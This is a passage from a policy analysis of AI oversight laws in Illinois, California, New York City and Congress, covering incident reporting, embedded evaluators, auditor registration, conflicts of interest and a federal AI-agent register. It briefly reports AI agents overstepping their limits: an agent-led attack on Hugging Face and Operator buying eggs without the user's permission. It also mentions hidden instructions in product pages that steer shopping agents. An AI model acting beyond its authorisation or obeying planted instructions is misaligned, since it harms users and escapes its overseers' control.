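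Developers also use agents internally that they have not yet sold and may never sell. The Illinois law requires a public report on a new frontier model only when the company makes it available to others, so the research model that led the attack would not have needed one. Large developers must normally send the state's emergency management agency a confidential summary of internal risks every three months, which partly makes up for this. But the company writes that summary itself, and the auditor might not check it until the following year.

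Incident reporting could fill some of the gap, but the Illinois definition is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident without injuries generally has to involve catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, points out that an earlier draft by the same sponsors allowed 15 days. Either period begins only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until it was over.

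### Evaluators inside the company

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended embedded researchers to the Senate, and Amodei's outline includes resident evaluators. Either would provide a more continuous check.

The main advantage of embedded evaluators is timing. One at OpenAI might have known about the May observations when the alarm sounded on June 27. An embedded evaluator could also examine a model at several points in training to see when a dangerous behaviour first appeared. A tester who receives the finished model a few weeks before release cannot do this, and by then the company has spent the money and may have promised customers a date.

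Being present does not give the evaluator the power to stop anything. An evaluator who disagreed with OpenAI's staff about the June 27 alert would have needed someone to report the disagreement to, such as a regulator who could order a pause.

Security is the most serious objection. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a foreign government could bribe or a thief could steal a laptop from, and a company cannot recall weights once somebody has copied them. Evaluators can run a model on the company's own computers without being able to download it, which reduces the risk, though they would still learn valuable research secrets. But a company could use security as an excuse to hide things, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act requires an IVO's security restrictions to be "narrowly tailored".

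The cost is easier to estimate. Ten evaluators at an assumed $600,000 each, including salary and overheads, would cost $6 million a year. That is 1.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit, and less than 0.4% for a company that earns $5 billion over three years. Finding the evaluators would be harder, since AI companies want to hire the same people. Even Illinois's less demanding audit, which starts in 2028, gives the field only about a year and a half to build expertise, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. Hobbhahn has an interest in the outcome, because Apollo does this kind of work.

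Banking shows the risk of relying only on having examiners on site. US regulators had dozens of examiners stationed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion on complicated bets. Examiners can miss a problem in a part of the company they are not watching, and they may come to share the outlook of the people they see every day.

### New York City's hiring audits

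New York City has enforced a compulsory algorithm audit since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 does not forbid employers from using a tool with a low ratio.

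For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found that 18 employers, under 5%, had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to job applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

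This freedom may also have distorted the published results. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have decided that its tool was not covered and published nothing.

The New York state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters did not reach the right department.

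Illinois should find missing audits more easily, because only a handful of companies qualify and large developers must register with the state from 2027. However, the number of operations a company used to train a model is much harder to verify than its revenue, and the law contains no procedure for checking the company's own count. The public is also unlikely to complain, because hardly anyone outside an AI company could tell that it had broken its safety plan, whereas a rejected job applicant may at least suspect that software was involved. Illinois will depend heavily on employees to report violations, and its law forbids developers to punish safety staff who do.

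## California's approved auditors and the proposed federal register of agents

Unlike Illinois, which has made audits compulsory, California has started by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws for this purpose on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets a state agency approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a federal register of companies that supply AI agents to consumers.

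### How California will approve verifiers

Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates auditors as IVOs for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria, and decide how it will suspend or remove an IVO. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) says the agency must certify IVOs by that date, but SB 813 sets a deadline only for the rules, so the first IVO could be approved later.

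As under the FRONTIER Act, applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency judges whether they are competent to use them. Two IVOs could therefore examine the same agent differently and reach different conclusions. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some companies that IVOs may assess will help shape the criteria.

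An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions. The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

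Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but SB 813 does not require it to report what it found at any company. No one has to hire an IVO in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California.

### The register of auditors

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a developer follows the safety plan that California requires it to publish, but not METR's inquiry into what OpenAI's agents had done.

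To register under AB 1405, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and the procedure it follows. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it does not require the agency to test those skills before accepting a registration.

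The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than those in SB 813:

- An auditor with a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence may not do the audit. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
- A firm may not audit a system or control that it designed, built or ran for the company.
- A firm may not assign someone who had a material role in the audited subject as an employee of the company during the previous 12 months.
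- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version has no waiting period, so an auditor can join the company within days of signing a favourable report, as long as the two sides did not discuss the job beforehand, a condition that is hard to enforce.

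AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the access or evidence available. Readers of an Illinois report are not guaranteed this information. But the California report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

The agency may investigate reports of misconduct. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them.

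The register may also be expensive for its size. The agency expected an earlier version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). AB 1405 lets the agency charge fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small research group. The final version may cost less, and the state could cover part of the cost from other funds.

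Demand for registered auditors will depend on other laws. As of July 2026, California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators had put audits into several bills and then taken them out. Business groups had complained that no framework existed for deciding who could audit AI or what standards auditors should follow. The two laws address much of that complaint, which makes it easier to pass an audit requirement later.

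### Certification as protection in court

The first version of SB 813 gave companies a strong reason to seek certification. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which means that the defendant would win even if the claimant proved carelessness. The only exception was intentional misconduct. Legislators weakened this protection in stages:

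| Version of SB 813 | Public body in charge | Effect of certification or audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After a hearing in April 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes the developer was careful unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special effect |
| After a hearing in July 2026 | A new state commission | Relevant but not conclusive |
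| Enacted in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

(Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the law creates the commission, but legislators had removed it by then.)

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains the objection to the bill's original version with a hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars. The fleet's owner notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the family could not have recovered anything from the owner or the developer, because neither intended the death. The owner would also have had a reason not to look for problems, since ignorance would make intent harder to prove.

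In the sandbox example above, the developer could spend $3 million on a sandbox to reduce its expected damages from $5 million to $1 million. With a complete defence, it would expect to pay almost nothing in damages either way, so it would buy the sandbox only if the certifier required it. The certifiers would have been private organisations competing for the developer's business, and the committee warned that they might lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

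Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. Legal protection would have given companies a reason to submit to those standards voluntarily. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, replied that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. If the standard was poor, they saw no reason for the victim to bear the loss.

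The rebuttable presumption of care that replaced the complete defence would probably have protected developers much less. A claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have changed little. It would have mattered most where a court might otherwise infer fault from the accident itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light.

Under the enacted text, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can hear that a company's agent passed an audit and still decide that the company was careless. A claimant might also use the auditor's criticisms against the company. Hiring an IVO therefore carries a legal risk as well as a benefit, and a company that expects a bad report can choose not to commission one. The Judiciary Committee had suggested that the trust of customers and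 public purchasers might be enough incentive for companies to seek verification. Insurers could add to that incentive by charging less to cover a verified agent, but SB 813 does not require them to.

Anthropic had endorsed both bills by August, and OpenAI announced its support in the hours before Newsom signed them, Gizmodo reports. Neither law obliges a developer to do anything, so the companies took on little immediate burden by supporting them. But the technology trade association TechNet opposed SB 813 in July because it expected each state to develop its own idea of good practice. It pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of independent verification.

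### The auditor paid by the audited

Both California laws let the company choose and pay its auditor. They forbid fees that depend on the result, but the prospect of future fees from the company could still influence an auditor.

Suppose an auditor expects a profit of $500,000 a year from a client for the next five years, or $2.5 million in total. If an unfavourable report carries a 40% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $1 million on average. Suppose also that a dishonest report, if discovered, would end the auditor's business, which is worth $10 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, dishonesty costs only $500,000 on average. Honesty becomes the cheaper choice when the chance of discovery rises above 10%.

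A government could therefore make bad audits more likely to be discovered, or prevent clients from punishing auditors by hiring someone else. AB 1405 does little of either. The agency investigates complaints but does not have to repeat a sample of audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic proposed in June that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a pooled fund for them. Neither law does this. Even unpaid investigators may need the company's help, as METR did when it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

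A two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, tested both remedies together. Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

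For the selected factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then visited some of the factories and repeated about 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles in smoke), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The same firms often worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

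More honest reports gave the regulator better information and also led the factories to pollute less. Emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the factories' emissions vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them. But it changed all three at once, so it cannot show whether central payment would work without the repeated readings. This matters for California because a future legislature might adopt only the cheapest part.

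A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company, though some AI audit findings can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor wrongly reports that staff handled each of five security alerts correctly, and each alert has a 20% chance of being examined again, the chance of catching at least one false report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Repeating an adequacy check would prove less, because a second expert may honestly disagree with the first.

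Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and few auditors know enough to examine them, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three firms that have all worked for the company before. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a factory. A company would have less reason to improve if an honest report went only to the company itself.

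### What a federal register of agents would contain

Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) register companies that provide agents people use on large online platforms, for instance to shop, manage social media accounts or handle their money. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), defines a large platform as one that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year.

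A provider would have to register before its agents could use the connections that platforms must build for them. This would apply even to people who run an agent only for personal use. Warner's summary of the bill describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents" (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026)), but the draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration that it meets the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Unless the FTC made providers wait for that evaluation, an agent could handle people's accounts for months before anyone other than its provider had examined it.

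The FTC could not recognise a certification body that a provider or platform owns or controls, or one that receives most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A body could still receive 40% of its revenue from one provider and the rest from that provider's competitors. A recognised body's certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that an agent complies with its duties under Warner's AI AGENT Act. California dropped a similar presumption, but that one concerned lawsuits over injuries.

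### The duty of loyalty

Warner's proposed duty of loyalty resembles that of a lawyer or trustee. An agent would not be allowed to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Because software cannot pay a fine, the provider would have to take reasonable steps to make sure its agents comply.

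An agent could use personal data only as needed for its task, which rules out selling the data or using it for advertising. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a provider could earn commissions as long as it does not put the user's interests second. A shopping agent that chose a more expensive shop because the shop paid its provider a commission would break that duty. The provider could not remove any of these duties through its terms of service, even with the user's consent.

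Operator's purchase of eggs without permission would probably be a breach, because it went against the user's instructions. It is less clear whether the user would get the money back. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and receives a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill also does not specify when an agent's decision binds the user to a contract.

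The draft requires loyalty only to the user and creates no general duty of care towards strangers. The agent that allegedly took another person's place in a fitness class may have served its user well. A platform could, however, deny access to an agent that repeatedly assists fraud or malicious activity.

The FTC could penalise violations as it does breaches of its own rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation. A provider that sold the data of 100,000 users could therefore face penalties for 100,000 violations, even if it had never broken the rules before.

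### Delegation, revocation and identity

When Geoffrey Fowler logged Operator into a grocery account, the shop could not easily tell the agent from its customer. Warner's bill would give agents a separate way to access platforms. The user would grant an agent limited authority, and the platform would check that the request came from the user and that the provider was on the register. The FTC would write the rules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop the technical standards.

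For example, a user might let an agent order groceries from one shop for a month but not change the delivery address. The agent would present a digital credential stating those limits, and the shop would refuse any request outside them. If the user withdrew permission after a week, the system would have to notify the shop promptly. This is safer than telling the agent to stop, because the shop would refuse its requests even if the agent didn't cooperate.

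An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. This addresses part of the problem Srinivasan described, in which one agent divides a job among several others. Each agent would also keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. But the user could tell the agent to delete records, and a dishonest user might have reason to do so after a dispute with a shop.

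Platforms could set security standards for agents where a threat makes such standards reasonably necessary, and would have to file them with the FTC. A platform that refused an agent access would have to explain why and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, but could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted.

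Like other agent identifiers, these controls work only if a provider seeks access through the proper channel, so they would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which Warner cited when introducing the bill. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to that attack. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

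### Safety or access to platforms

One criticism of the AI AGENT Act is that it is mainly a competition law. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) gives its official purpose as "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs" in online services. Much of the June draft concerns platforms' duties to agents. Platforms would have to admit rival agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms, give them connections equivalent to those the platforms' own agents use, and keep any fees proportionate to the cost and risk of access. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* traces the idea to rules that let people keep their phone number when they switched phone companies, and to Warner's unsuccessful ACCESS Act of 2019.

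Warner is open about this aim. His office argues that consumers need a real choice of agents, and that choice works only if the agents are safe. Competition could also support the duty of loyalty, because a user who distrusts a platform's own shopping agent could replace it without leaving the platform. Platforms that earn money from ads have reason to resist, since an agent loyal to its user might ignore the ads and look for the lowest price.

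But compulsory access could make platforms less safe. Every new connection gives attackers another possible way in, and a platform would have to justify keeping a suspicious agent out. Sellers could also plant hidden instructions in their product pages to make even a loyal agent buy the wrong thing or reveal personal information. Davis Wright Tremaine expects regulators to find it hard to distinguish such manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The FTC would have to judge the security of many agents and settle disputes between their providers and some of the world's largest companies. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.
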